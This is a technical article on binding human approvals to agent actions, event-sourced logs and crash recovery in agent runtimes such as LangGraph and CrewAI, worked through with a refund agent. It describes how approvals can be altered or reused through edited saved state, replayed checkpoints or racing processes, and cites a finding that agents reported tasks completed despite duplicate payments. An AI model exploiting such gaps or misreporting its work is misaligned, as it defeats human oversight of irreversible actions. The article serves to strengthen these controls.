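In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, nine by running them and one by reading its code. They asked whether anyone other than the approver could change the action between approval and execution, either by resuming the paused run or by editing its saved state. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms.

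| Approval mechanism | What executes after approval | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The call whose identifier and arguments match the approved ones | Holds |
| AutoGen code approval | The approved code | Holds |
| MCP Python SDK | Arguments that stay on the server | Holds |
| Google ADK | The approved call, unless someone edits the session store | Partial |
| LangGraph | Whatever arguments are in the saved state on resumption | Fails |
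| Agno | Whatever arguments are in the saved state on resumption | Fails |
| Pydantic AI | Arguments in a message history that the caller supplies | Fails |
| CrewAI pre-call hook | Arguments that a later hook can change | Fails, low severity |

The result for MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, is weaker than it looks. The client can't change the arguments, but the server writes the approval question, which is only text. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical questions, and both ran after the user accepted. An auditor couldn't tell from the answer which payment the user had agreed to.

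Kodathala and colleagues concluded from reading the interfaces that none of the runtimes produces an approval record an outsider could verify. Approvals are usually unsigned flags in the run's saved state, and in five mechanisms, restoring an older state lets one approval take effect twice. A careful integrator can fix several of these defaults, but a pause for approval doesn't necessarily leave usable evidence.

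The wording the approver sees also affects the decision. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card generated from the actual call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study had no human approvers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. The results still support storing a display generated from the call and keeping the agent's explanation separate.

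### Checking at the service, the harness or both

The strongest reason to check approvals at the service is that only the service can combine the check and the change in one step. A check there also covers writes that bypass the harness. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires either that one transaction verify the permit, use it up and make the change, or that the recipient redeem the permit before applying a change that is safe to repeat.

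A harness check can use the plan, the reviewer's identity and the state of the run, and it can refuse an action early enough for the agent to ask again. It is also often the only option, because many services don't accept evidence of approval. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser check that ties approval to the exact pending action and verifies it again just before the action is sent.

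Harness measures that leave a gap between check and use are less effective. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed rewriting prompts, monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls, and merging those pairs into single tools. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

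Santos-Grueiro's scripted LangChain tests are a good argument for checking approval in both the harness and the service. The harness check blocked six unauthorized attempts before the tool ran. The service check blocked three more, including one where the owner withdrew approval after the harness check and one that went directly to the service.

If the service can't check approvals, a separate program should hold the only credential for the action and send nothing without a matching approval. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) build their design around such a program in *Guarded Commits*. They warn that coding agents often run with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the program. Even if the agent can't reach the credential, an approval may be withdrawn after the program sends the request. *Matoi* (2026) notes that withdrawing an approval locally can't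 recall a request already on its way to GitHub. The record should then show only that the approval was in force when the request was sent, not that it was still in force when the change was committed.

### What the approval entry must contain

A log line such as "Alice approved" is not enough for a later check, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, because it doesn't identify what Alice approved or under which policy. Their design writes a structured approval record before the action, then checks four conditions at commit:

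- The run passed through the approval step required for its path.
- The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start.
- The action uses the exact content approved.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets its own conditions.

If a reviewer edits the content, the record keeps digests of the original, the edit and the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed such records from 271,035 public traces. This shows the format is workable, but not that it prevents errors in a live system.

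Bindschaedler and colleagues judge the action by the policy version fixed at the start, so a stricter policy adopted midway wouldn't block it. Santos-Grueiro's method can instead require the policy in force at commit. Using the later version is safer for refunds and other irreversible actions, although it will interrupt more work. In either case, the record needs both policy versions, or an examiner can't tell which rule the system applied.

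Other designs suggest further fields. *Loop Engineering* (2026) treats an approval as a receipt that records the actor, action, target, version, scope, issue time and whether it has been used. A new version of the code voids the approval. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes a fix that ties approval to a command's arguments, working directory, agent and session context, and a digest of its environment. European payment rules, which Kodathala and colleagues take as a model, tie an authentication code to the amount and payee, so a change to either voids the code.

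For the refund agent, these requirements come to the following:

| Fields | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|
| Approval number, approver, role and requester | Whether an authorised person other than the requester approved |
| Tool, order, amount, currency, payee and all other arguments, with a digest | Whether the service received the approved request |
| Versions of the order, the policy and any other facts relied on | Whether the reasons for approval still held |
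| Expected changes and the unit of comparison | Whether the action had extra or missing effects |
| The display shown to the approver and the version of the program that produced it | Whether the approver saw the real action |
| Issue time, expiry, permitted uses and any withdrawal | Whether the approval was live and unused |
| Run, plan version, path and required earlier steps | Whether this run could use the approval |

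These fields need a matching commit entry, preferably written by the service. The entry should contain the approval number, the request as received, the versions found at commit, the decision and the service's identifier for the payment. Without it, an examiner can tell what the manager approved but not whether the service made that change.

Both sides must format the request identically before computing its digest, and an examiner needs the original arguments and the formatting rules to repeat the calculation. Kodathala and colleagues found Microsoft's approval design the strongest of the third-party designs they tested. In that design, however, three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language, so a correct refund could look like a mismatch. Storing amounts as whole numbers of cents avoids this problem with decimals.

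## Event sourcing: deriving an agent's state from its log

A harness usually saves state to decide what to do next and separately writes a log for people to read later. The two can disagree without anyone noticing. If a developer adds a second way to mark a refund as completed and forgets to log it, the agent works as well as before, but the log is wrong. Event sourcing removes this risk by treating the log as the source of truth and computing the state from it.

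*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) describes the pattern for business software. The program records every change to its state as an event in a log, and nothing else may change the state. It can then discard the state and rebuild it from the log, either as it is now or as it was at any earlier moment. If an event was wrong, the program can also replay the log with that event corrected to compute the state that would have resulted.

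### Commands, events and the fold

A command is a request that the program may refuse, such as "pay refund R4". An event is a fact stated in the past tense, such as "payment of R4 requested". Young's *CQRS Documents* explains that the log should hold events because replaying a command such as "add 2 socks" might reserve the socks again in an inventory system, or fail if the rules have changed since the original order.

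Young (2021), in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, defines current state as a left fold of past events. A fold starts from an initial value and applies the same function to each event in order:

s₀ = empty, and sₙ = apply(sₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Here is the fold for five events from a refund agent's run.

| Event | State after applying it |
|---|---|
| 1. Refund R3 approved, $40 | R3 approved; total paid $0 |
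| 2. Payment of R3 requested | R3 requested; total paid $0 |
| 3. Payment of R3 confirmed | R3 paid; total paid $40 |
| 4. Refund R4 approved, $60 | R3 paid, R4 approved; total paid $40 |
| 5. Payment of R4 requested | R3 paid, R4 requested; total paid $40 |

An examiner can recover the harness's state from before anyone approved R4 by stopping the fold after event 3. If the log is long, the harness can save a snapshot of the state at some event and resume the fold from there.

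A projection is the code that folds events into a view, and the same log can have several projections. One that adds up confirmed payments gives $40, while one that adds up money committed gives $100, because it includes R4. *A Functional Foundation for CQRS/ES* (2014) compares projections to journalists and politicians who draw different conclusions from the same events. An examiner who receives only a total therefore needs to know which projection produced it.

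Corrections also go into the log as new events. Young's example is an accountant who mistakenly transfers 10,000 instead of 1,000. The accountant reverses the full 10,000 and then enters 1,000, so an auditor can see both the error and the intended amount.

The main benefit of event sourcing for an audit trail is that a change missing from the log is also missing from the state, so omissions tend to show up as faulty behaviour, which doesn't happen with a separate log. If the program never computes its state from the log, this benefit is lost, and arc42's *event sourcing*, a software-architecture reference, recommends a plain audit log because it takes less work.

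Replay needs special handling when the program calls outside systems. Fowler routes these calls through a gateway, which blocks outgoing updates during replay and returns saved answers to queries. Without the saved answers, a 5 December event replayed on 20 December would use the exchange rate from 20 December. Calls that both change something and return an answer, such as payments, cause the most trouble. Agents add another complication because a model may produce different output from the same prompt the next time.

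### Three designs for agents

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design in which coding agents cannot write to the project or the log. An agent can only propose a change in a fixed format. A deterministic program, the orchestrator, checks the proposal against a schema and the rules for that kind of task. It then rejects the proposal or writes the file, appends events to the log, and recomputes the task list from the log. A verification command replays the log and compares a digest of the resulting task list with the stored digest.

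A match shows that the stored task list follows from the log. It doesn't cover the contents of the files, so verification would still pass if someone overwrote the agent's code by hand. The architecture also calls for recording an event before any irreversible effect, but the implementation writes the file first and then appends the event. A crash between the two steps leaves a changed file with no event recording the change.

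dos Santos Filho tried ESAA on two projects and claims only that it is feasible. One was a landing page with 9 tasks and 49 events. The other was a clinical dashboard on which four agents worked for about 15 hours, producing 86 events and finishing 31 of 50 tasks. Both passed verification, but the orchestrator never had to reject a proposal, so the projects didn't exercise that safeguard. The dashboard's log also left out file writes, on the grounds that a reader can infer them from each task's start and finish. An auditor would want exactly those events. The log has 30 completion events for 31 finished tasks. One task may have been finished before the log began, but the counts alone don't settle it.

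*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) extends the pattern to the model's replies with a runtime called ActiveGraph. On the first run, models and tools run normally, and ActiveGraph stores each model reply under a digest of the entire request and each tool reply under the tool's name and a digest of its arguments. During replay, ActiveGraph returns the stored reply to a matching request instead of making a new call. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This catches code that depends on something unrecorded, such as the current time.

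Strict replay shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded run, but not that a tool's reply was true. Nakajima notes that a tool still changes the outside world when it first runs. Balance checks before and after a refund can also have the same tool name and arguments but different replies, so the name and arguments alone can't distinguish the two calls.

Nakajima reports only a demonstration, an investment review of three companies. It involved 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and all the replies came from recorded files. Two runs produced identical logs, which confirms that the surrounding code is deterministic but provides little evidence about live use.

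*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the order of writes. Only one component, the sequencer, can append to an agent's log. Models, tools and timers leave their results in a queue. On each pass, the sequencer logs the new results and folds the log to determine what work is now due, such as a model call or a tool call. It stores these obligations before starting the work.

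If the process dies, the log already lists everything it could have started. After a restart, the sequencer closes unfinished items as it would after an ordinary interruption. Machine-checked proofs show that the modelled sequencer starts each owed action once. Eisenach and colleagues state that this recovers the conversation, but that a crash after an outside effect and before its result is recorded can leave a call that someone must check or safely retry.

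The evaluation used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts per task. L3M with a command shell succeeded at least once on 41.7% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for Claude Code. The tests measured useful work and the overhead of reviewing actions, but not recovery from crashes.

ESAA's implementation can produce an effect that has no event in the log, while L3M can log an event whose effect never occurs. L3M's failure is better for an auditor, who can tell from the unfinished entry what to investigate.

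### One refund, six places to crash

Replay checks that S = fold(L), where S is the stored state and L is the log. It doesn't check either one against the payment service's database. If the harness logged R4 as paid when it wasn't, replay would reproduce the error every time, and a hash chain over the log would still verify.

The dual-write problem can cause errors like this even when the code has no bug. It arises when a program has to make related facts permanent in two systems and no single transaction covers both. To pay R4, a careful harness logs the planned payment, calls the payment service, receives the reply and logs the outcome, but it can crash at any point in this sequence.

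| When the harness crashes | What the log shows for R4 | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before logging the intention | Approved | Not paid |
| After logging the intention, before sending the request | Requested, no outcome | Not paid |
| After sending the request, before the service acts | Requested, no outcome | Not paid yet, but the payment may still go through |
| After the service pays, before the reply arrives | Requested, no outcome | Paid |
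| After the reply arrives, before logging the outcome | Requested, no outcome | Paid, but the harness has lost the reply |
| After logging the outcome | Paid | Paid |

The log is identical in the four middle rows. A harness that always retries after a restart pays twice if the service had already paid, which is one way R4 could have ended up with two payments in the earlier example. If the harness never retries, the customer gets nothing when the request was never sent.

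*Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) proves that better code in the harness can't solve this. The proof constructs two possible states after a crash, in which the sender's records are identical but the receiver has accepted the operation in only one. A recovery procedure that reads only the sender's records must make the same choice in both, so it either duplicates the effect in one state or omits it in the other. The result also holds for a simple program that sends a message and then saves its position, where the two states differ only in when the crash happened. Andreakis studied a mathematical model rather than any product, but a real harness lacks the same information.

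### Remedies and their costs

Logging the intention and the outcome as separate events shows which payments have an unknown outcome. If the harness logged only outcomes, every unfinished payment would look unattempted. If it logged "R4 paid" before making the call, the entry would be false whenever the call failed. Logging both events requires an extra durable write before each effect, and every projection needs a third status, "outcome unknown", alongside paid and unpaid.

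Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this overhead by injecting faults into a small agent runtime, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. Without the records made before and after each action and two related protections, all 170 relevant effects lacked a final entry in the runtime's ledger. With these protections, none did. The full runtime completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version and stored about 10 kilobytes more per action. The relative slowdown was large because the actions were tiny database writes. On Windows, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer, which is minor next to a model call lasting seconds.

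**A transactional outbox** prevents the harness from losing an intention. The harness saves its own state change and a message to send later in one database transaction, so the database saves both or neither. A separate program, the relay, then sends the messages from the outbox. But the relay must both send each message and record that it did so, and Andreakis points out that this is the same dual-write problem again. As *VirtualSet* (2026) notes, an outbox makes delivery at-least-once, so the receiver has to recognise duplicates.

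*Cordon* (2026) adapts the outbox for agents. Each entry records the destination, an idempotency key, the action's authorisation state, and whether Cordon has released the action. An auditor can therefore distinguish a blocked action from one that left the system. Cordon can cancel a pending action but can't undo a released one. While a payment waits in the outbox, the agent can't use its result in the next step.

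An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that resending a request with the same key until the service replies gives exactly one effect, if the service acts on each key at most once. In Li's simulated services, offering keys for every write cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. When requests arrived late, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

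The harness should therefore choose the key. In a 17-run pilot reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a model supplied its own identifiers and often gave a new one to an operation it had already completed. ESAA's format puts the key in the agent's output, so it carries this risk unless the orchestrator dictates the value. Keys derived from the request's content can match operations that are actually separate, such as two $40 refunds owed to one customer with identical details. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 recoveries that caused harm and found that such keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of them, but in 30 runs the keys would also have matched writes that the task needed.

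For refunds, the approval number makes a good key, as long as each approval permits only one payment. The harness should store the key in the intention event before making the call, so that the key survives a crash. The service has to keep a record of the key for as long as a retry could arrive. Andreakis shows that once the receiver no longer has a record of an accepted identifier, it may treat a replay as new work. Keys don't prevent errors in the original action, such as a payment to the wrong customer.

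**Querying the service before retrying** lets the runtime determine whether an effect happened when the log doesn't show it. When Xu disabled this query but kept the keys and the ledger, no effects were duplicated, but the outcome was unknown after all 100 crashes that followed an effect. With the query enabled, the runtime resolved all 100. This is a strong result for the mechanism, although Xu tested it on only one local database, which always supported the lookup.

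A query can still mislead the harness if the original request hasn't arrived yet. The service correctly reports no payment, the harness sends a second request, and then both go through. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one effect unless the harness knows the longest time a request can take. In the simulation, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated 0.5% of writes when only the reply was lost, but 56% when the request was still in transit.

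Waiting before the query works if delays are short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes. When services accepted keys and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in 1.5 minutes. Andreakis describes another option, in which the receiver, once recovery starts, rejects requests sent before the crash. This makes the query's answer safe to act on, but the receiver may reject an old request that would have finished the job.

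A refund agent can combine these measures. It logs the intended refund with a key, then sends the request with that key. After a crash, it queries the service by key, resends with the same key if there is no payment, and logs the answer. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) likewise treats a lost reply as "outcome unknown" until a retry or query by identifier resolves it. If the service offers neither keys nor a reliable lookup, the harness should leave the entry unresolved and ask a person to check. The agent's closing message can't replace this check, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate.

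### Drift without a crash

Projections often run a little behind the log. Young considers this acceptable for most queries, but says a program needs current state when it processes a command. An agent that reads an outdated projection could see R4 as approved but not yet requested, and request the payment again. arc42 recommends an alert based on the age of the oldest unprocessed event. For an audit, each projection should also include the number of the last event it covers. Otherwise, an examiner can't tell whether a missing payment is absent from the log or hasn't reached the projection yet.

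New code can change a view even when the log stays the same. Suppose an old projection counted requested payments as paid and gave a total of $100 for the five events above. After a fix, a rebuild gives $40. The new total is correct, but a manager may have stopped further refunds because of the old one. Under Young's rule, developers never edit a projection; they create a new one and run it from the first event. The audit trail should also record which projection version produced each figure that a person or agent relied on, and preferably the figure itself.

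Fowler separates bug fixes from business rules that change over time. If a fee was $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards, replay has to apply the fee in force on each event's date. A fix is harder to apply when the bug affected an outside system, because rebuilding the state doesn't reverse a payment the faulty code sent.

Agents have a similar problem with prompts. L3M computes each prompt from its log, but adds model-specific notes that it doesn't store in the log. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a request exactly also requires those notes and the version of the code that formatted the request.

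The meaning of an event's fields can also change between format versions. If early events give amounts in dollars and later ones in cents, new code may read R3's "40" as 40 cents. Replay will then give the same wrong total every time, and a newly computed digest will match it. Each event therefore needs a format version, and the replay code needs a tested conversion for every old version. Nakajima calls format changes a real operational burden even with migration tools.

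ESAA's format went from 15 event types in its first project to 5 in its second, and the events in the published extract of the later log have no version number. A "complete" event in that log covers work that the earlier format recorded as several events, including the file write. Code that looks for file-write events would find none in the later log, even though the agents had changed files.

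## Crashes, retries and resumed runs

Most agent frameworks resume a stopped run from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the harness's state at one moment, rather than rebuilding that state from a full list of events. The run may have stopped because its process crashed or because it reached an interrupt, where it waits for a person's answer. In either case, the checkpoint doesn't include anything that happened after it was saved, so the harness may repeat effects from that period.

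### Where a resumed run starts

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows, divides a run into nodes, which are functions that each do one piece of work. According to LangChain, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of nodes and saves each node's output as the node finishes. LangChain's *Durable execution* says that a resumed run restarts at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the exact line.

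When a run resumes after a person answers an approval request, any code before the request in the same node runs again. LangChain advises developers to place side effects after the request or in a separate node. In a forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes getting duplicate log lines on every resume. An auditor counting those lines would see two approval requests where there was one. The developer found an internal flag that marks resumed runs, but it also turns on for ordinary retries.

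How much a crash loses in LangGraph depends on when it is set to save checkpoints. In "sync" mode, it finishes saving before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run ends or pauses. In "async" and "exit" modes, a new run can issue a refund before any checkpoint exists. If the process then crashes, LangGraph's store has no record that the run started. LangChain suggests first recording the start of each run in a separate database.

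### How R4 came to have two payments

A crash between the payment and the next checkpoint explains R4's two payments in the earlier ten-refund run:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint that lists R1, R2 and R3 as completed.
2. It sends the R4 request, and the payment service pays the customer.
3. The harness's process dies before it marks R4 as completed or emits an event.
4. A new process loads the checkpoint, where R4 is approved but not completed.
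5. The new process pays R4 again, marks it as completed and emits one event.

The harness lists ten completed refunds, with R4 appearing once, but the payment service has eleven payments, two of them for R4. The process that requested the first R4 payment stopped before logging it. The harness's list therefore looks the same as it would after a normal run.

This is at-least-once execution, in which every effect happens but some may happen more than once. Marking R4 as completed before paying it would give at-most-once execution, in which a crash can leave R4 permanently unpaid. Neither order gives exactly-once execution without help from the payment service, such as idempotency keys.

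Retries can cause the same duplicate without a crash. In Li's simulated services, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% when client software retried failed requests without notifying the agent. Because the network sometimes delivered a single request twice, even a recovery program that could see requests still in transit reached only 87% when some writes didn't accept keys.

### The resume contract

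Frameworks differ on what a resume should do, and many developers learn the rules only when something repeats. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract of six properties:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A recovered run continues from the last saved state | After R3, the run resumes with three completed refunds, not an empty list |
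| Effect exactly-once | No effect repeats within one branch of a run | A crash after paying R4 doesn't lead to a second payment |
| Fork determinism | Each deliberate branch follows its own answer | "Approve" pays R4 on one branch, and "reject" leaves it unpaid on another |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks its schema | A refund with no amount causes an error instead of a bad checkpoint |
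| Consume-once | One resume at most uses an approval, and repeats have no effect | A second click on "approve" does nothing |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records lead to identical recovery decisions | Two recoveries from the same files both skip R3 |

A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan adds a requirement that runs eventually finish.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose "approve" arrives a second time for R4. It may be an accidental repeat, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which should run. If the two messages are identical, nothing distinguishes the two cases, and Khan proves that even a random choice will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The message therefore needs a field that marks a deliberate branch.

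### Testing frameworks without a language model

Khan tested the July 2026 versions of five frameworks using short Python programs that call the save and resume functions directly. The main tests don't use a language model, so their results don't vary with a model's output. In most of them, Khan fixed the crash point, either by raising an exception or by killing the process once a particular write had finished.

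Every effect increases a counter outside the framework's saved state. In the tests that use databases on disk, it also adds a row to an effect ledger, a separate database that the framework doesn't control. Adding the row is the test effect, so an effect can't happen without appearing in the ledger. The outside count was essential because several duplicates left no sign in the framework's own state. The tests are a good measure of whether a framework calls a tool again, but they don't cover how a real payment provider would handle the second call.

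### Completed work that runs again

The table shows what happened to effects that had already completed when Khan resumed a run.

| Framework and resume path | Completed effect | Compared with the vendor's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9, after a human interrupt | Happens once | Agrees |
| LangGraph 1.2.9, after a crash | Repeats | Contradicts it |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoint restore | Repeats; final state looks correct | Contradicts it |
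| CrewAI 1.15.2, `@persist` | Repeats; final state is wrong | No statement either way |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, separate steps before and after the answer | Happens once | No conflict |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Repeats | Agrees; developers must make earlier work safe to repeat |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, restored state | Happens once | No conflict |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1, after a crash inside a step | Happens once, but the run cannot resume | Contradicts it |

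CrewAI's two results show that the framework's state is a poor guide to what happened. In the test, the first step adds 1 to a running total and the second adds 10, but the second step crashes on the first attempt. With `@persist`, CrewAI restores the total of 1 and runs both steps again, ending at 12. With checkpoint restore, it rebuilds the state from its starting values and runs both steps, ending at the correct total of 11. The first step's effect has happened twice in both cases. If that step charges a card, the customer pays twice, and the only sign of this in either total is the incorrect 12. CrewAI's *Checkpointing* says a restored run will "resume without re-running completed work", though it labels the feature an early release.

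LangGraph is exactly-once across human interrupts and at-least-once across crashes. The interrupt result applies only to nodes and tasks that had finished before the pause. Earlier code in the paused node runs again, as described above. To test crashes, Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's output. A new process ran the task again, raising the ledger count from 1 to 2. In another test with five saves, Khan killed the process after each save in turn. Completed work repeated after each of the first four, and the run was over by the fifth.

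According to LangChain's documentation, a resumed run doesn't rerun successful nodes. This was true in a narrower test, where one of two parallel nodes raised an exception and the same process retried. A developer who tests recovery only by raising exceptions could therefore see the documented behaviour and miss the duplicates that follow a real crash.

These failures can be avoided. Khan ran a similar workload on DBOS, an engine that records each step's result and reuses it after a crash, and it passed every test. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to process a person's answer to an approval request, but this matters little if the person took an hour to answer.

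### Stored answers that never take effect

In another LangGraph test, Khan answered an approval request with "true", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangChain's documentation presents returning to a checkpoint as a way to start a new branch. LangGraph stored both answers but acted on "true" both times.

The consequences were worse in tests with live Claude models. In all 80 runs where the second answer contained an edited value, the agent called the tool again with the original value. A manager who reopened R4's approval to reduce the refund from $60 to $40 could trigger a second $60 payment. The saved data would contain the $40 answer, so an auditor might conclude that the manager's correction had taken effect. The log therefore needs to record every answer received and which answer each branch used.

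LangGraph also saved invalid state without raising an error. In the test, a node added an empty value to a list declared to hold text items. When this happened in the last step, nothing alerted the caller. When it happened earlier, an error appeared one step later, and the functions for reading the run's saved state failed from then on. One bad value can therefore cut off an examiner's normal access to the run's history.

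### One approval used by several processes

If someone answers a LangGraph approval again after the run has finished, LangGraph silently discards the answer, and it has no effect. The result is different when several processes answer a pending approval at almost the same time, which could happen if a web server retries a slow request on another machine.

Khan tried this with 2 to 16 processes, delays of up to 25 milliseconds between them, and two databases, repeating each of the 40 combinations ten times. The 400 approvals should have produced 400 effects but produced 2,628. In 36 of the 40 combinations, every process produced the effect every time. In the other four, at least 93% did. When 16 processes started together, every approval produced 16 effects on both databases.

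The cause is a gap between reading the approval and recording its use. Each process loads the checkpoint, finds the approval still waiting and starts the approved node. LangGraph doesn't reliably record that the approval has been used until the node finishes, so a slower node leaves a longer gap. When the node took two seconds, answers spread over one second all triggered its effect. The saved state contained only one branch, so the extra effects appeared only in the outside ledger.

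R4's two payments could therefore also have come from two processes using the same approval. To distinguish this from a crash, an examiner would need each process's start time, each attempt's number, and a record of every resume.

#### When the payment is right and the approval trail is wrong

Khan divides consume-once into two clauses. The first allows only one resume to use an approval, and the second requires any repeated resume to have no effect. LangGraph's race condition violates both, but a system can violate the first while satisfying the second.

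Suppose a manager approves R5 once, and two processes each treat that approval as permission to pay. Both send the same idempotency key, so the payment service pays only once. The customer receives the right amount, but two processes have used an approval meant for one.

If both processes log their use of the approval, an auditor will find two uses and one payment, and may spend time looking for a second payment that never existed. If the saved state keeps only one branch, the auditor will find one approval, one use and one payment, and wrongly conclude that the approval control works. The control let both processes through, and only the payment service prevented a duplicate. The same harness could send an approved email twice if the email service doesn't accept idempotency keys.

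Comparing payments with approvals can't detect an approval that was used twice but had only one effect. The builder has to record each use of an approval as a separate event, in a table that permits only one successful use per approval number. The builder should record refused attempts too. Khan demonstrated this case in a formal model, not in a running framework, so how often it happens is unknown. But any harness that combines LangGraph's race with a payment service that honours keys could produce it.

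Restoring an old checkpoint can also remove approvals and payments from an agent's state. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval, authorises payment to one supplier, and then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier. Zheng and colleagues keep authorisations in a separate record that a restore can't change, and make the restored call reuse the original authorisation.

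To distinguish a repeated call from a new one, the record must link each call to the action it refers to. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorisations but require opposite decisions because the links differ. Saving every tool call and authorisation is therefore not enough. A restored "pay R5" call must carry the same action number as the original, or nobody can tell whether it is a repeat or a new payment.

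### What the formal model proves

Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The correct version satisfied all six properties in a small setup with 59 distinct states and in a larger one with 7.4 million. A separate machine-checked proof extends the result to setups of any size. When Khan introduced typical faults one at a time, such as restarting from the first task, the program found a violation within four to six steps.

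These results show that one system can satisfy all six properties at once, and that most of the properties are separate requirements. For example, the clause about using an approval once can fail while everything else holds. The results don't prove anything about LangGraph or CrewAI, and Khan doesn't claim that the six properties are complete. The main model treats using an approval as one uninterrupted step, so it can't represent several processes racing to use the same approval. Khan had to build a companion model for that failure.

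Another model describes LangGraph itself, specifically how it chooses between stored answers. Khan derived the model by reading the source code, then wrote down predictions for four new test sequences before running them, and all four were correct. This is good evidence for the model's explanation of why the second answer went unused, but it doesn't cover the rest of LangGraph.

### REMIT, a partial repair

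Khan also built REMIT, a program that sits between LangGraph and its checkpoint database. It blocks invalid state from being saved, and it makes LangGraph use the new answer when someone deliberately starts a branch. REMIT added less than 5% to the time LangGraph took to handle an interrupt.

The first fix for simultaneous answers checked for an earlier use of the approval when LangGraph saved the answer. LangGraph saves the answer while the approved node is running, so the check rejected the losing process only after that process's effect had happened. In the second version, each process must claim the approval when it loads the checkpoint, and the database accepts only one claim. With this version, one effect occurred in every repetition on both databases, and the losing process stopped before reaching the approved node.

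This protection is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to resume a run and to inspect it. With the protection on, a dashboard that displays a waiting approval would use up that approval unless the dashboard's developer sets a special option. Anyone who adds REMIT therefore has to check every tool that reads the saved state, including the auditor's tools.

Khan's listed repairs don't address LangGraph repeating completed work after a crash, so effects still need keys or another safeguard at the outside service. The proofs for REMIT cover its main decision rules. Khan tested the Python code around those rules but didn't prove it correct.

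### How far the measurements reach

Khan is an independent researcher who works alone and personally ran the repeat tests on other machines. The source repository was still private when the paper came out. Khan discloses that one result labelled as coming from a second machine was a renamed copy of the first machine's file. An automatic check now looks for such copies. Khan withdrew another finding, that CrewAI sometimes wrote no checkpoint files, after it failed to recur with a fixed set of software packages.

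The strongest results, such as CrewAI's 11 and 12, are those anyone can reproduce with a few lines of code and an outside counter. The study doesn't estimate how often these failures happen in real deployments. It covers killed processes but not power cuts or damaged disks.

The defects have lasted through several releases. LangGraph ignored the second answer and saved invalid state in all five versions Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. CrewAI's checkpoint restore repeated completed work in every tested release that had the feature. Two other LangGraph defects appeared in the 1.1 series and were gone by 1.2.9, so an upgrade can introduce defects or remove them.

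Later release notes announce only partial changes. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a strict resume mode that refuses out-of-date answers in version 1.2.20, released on 5 November 2026. This mode may not stop simultaneous answers, since neither is out of date when it arrives. The notes for versions 1.2.20 to 1.2.24 don't mention a fix for repeated work after a crash. Since version 1.2.12, LangGraph has also been able to check the format of a person's answer, but this doesn't check the state it saves. CrewAI's notes up to version 1.15.20 list no fix for checkpoint restore. Developers sometimes change behaviour without announcing it, so the only way to be sure about an installed version is to test it.

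### A crash test for builders

The test needs a stand-in for the payment service, running as a separate process with its own database. The stand-in should store every request it receives and every payment it makes, because two requests with the same idempotency key can result in one payment.

1. Start a run of several refunds, and make the stand-in signal as soon as it has stored the R4 payment.
2. Kill the harness at that signal, before it saves its next checkpoint. Use a forced kill (SIGKILL on Linux), which gives the program no chance to tidy up.
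3. Start a new process and resume the run under the same identifier.
4. Count the requests and payments for R4 in the stand-in's database, and compare them with the harness's list and the log.

| Requests for R4 | Payments for R4 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
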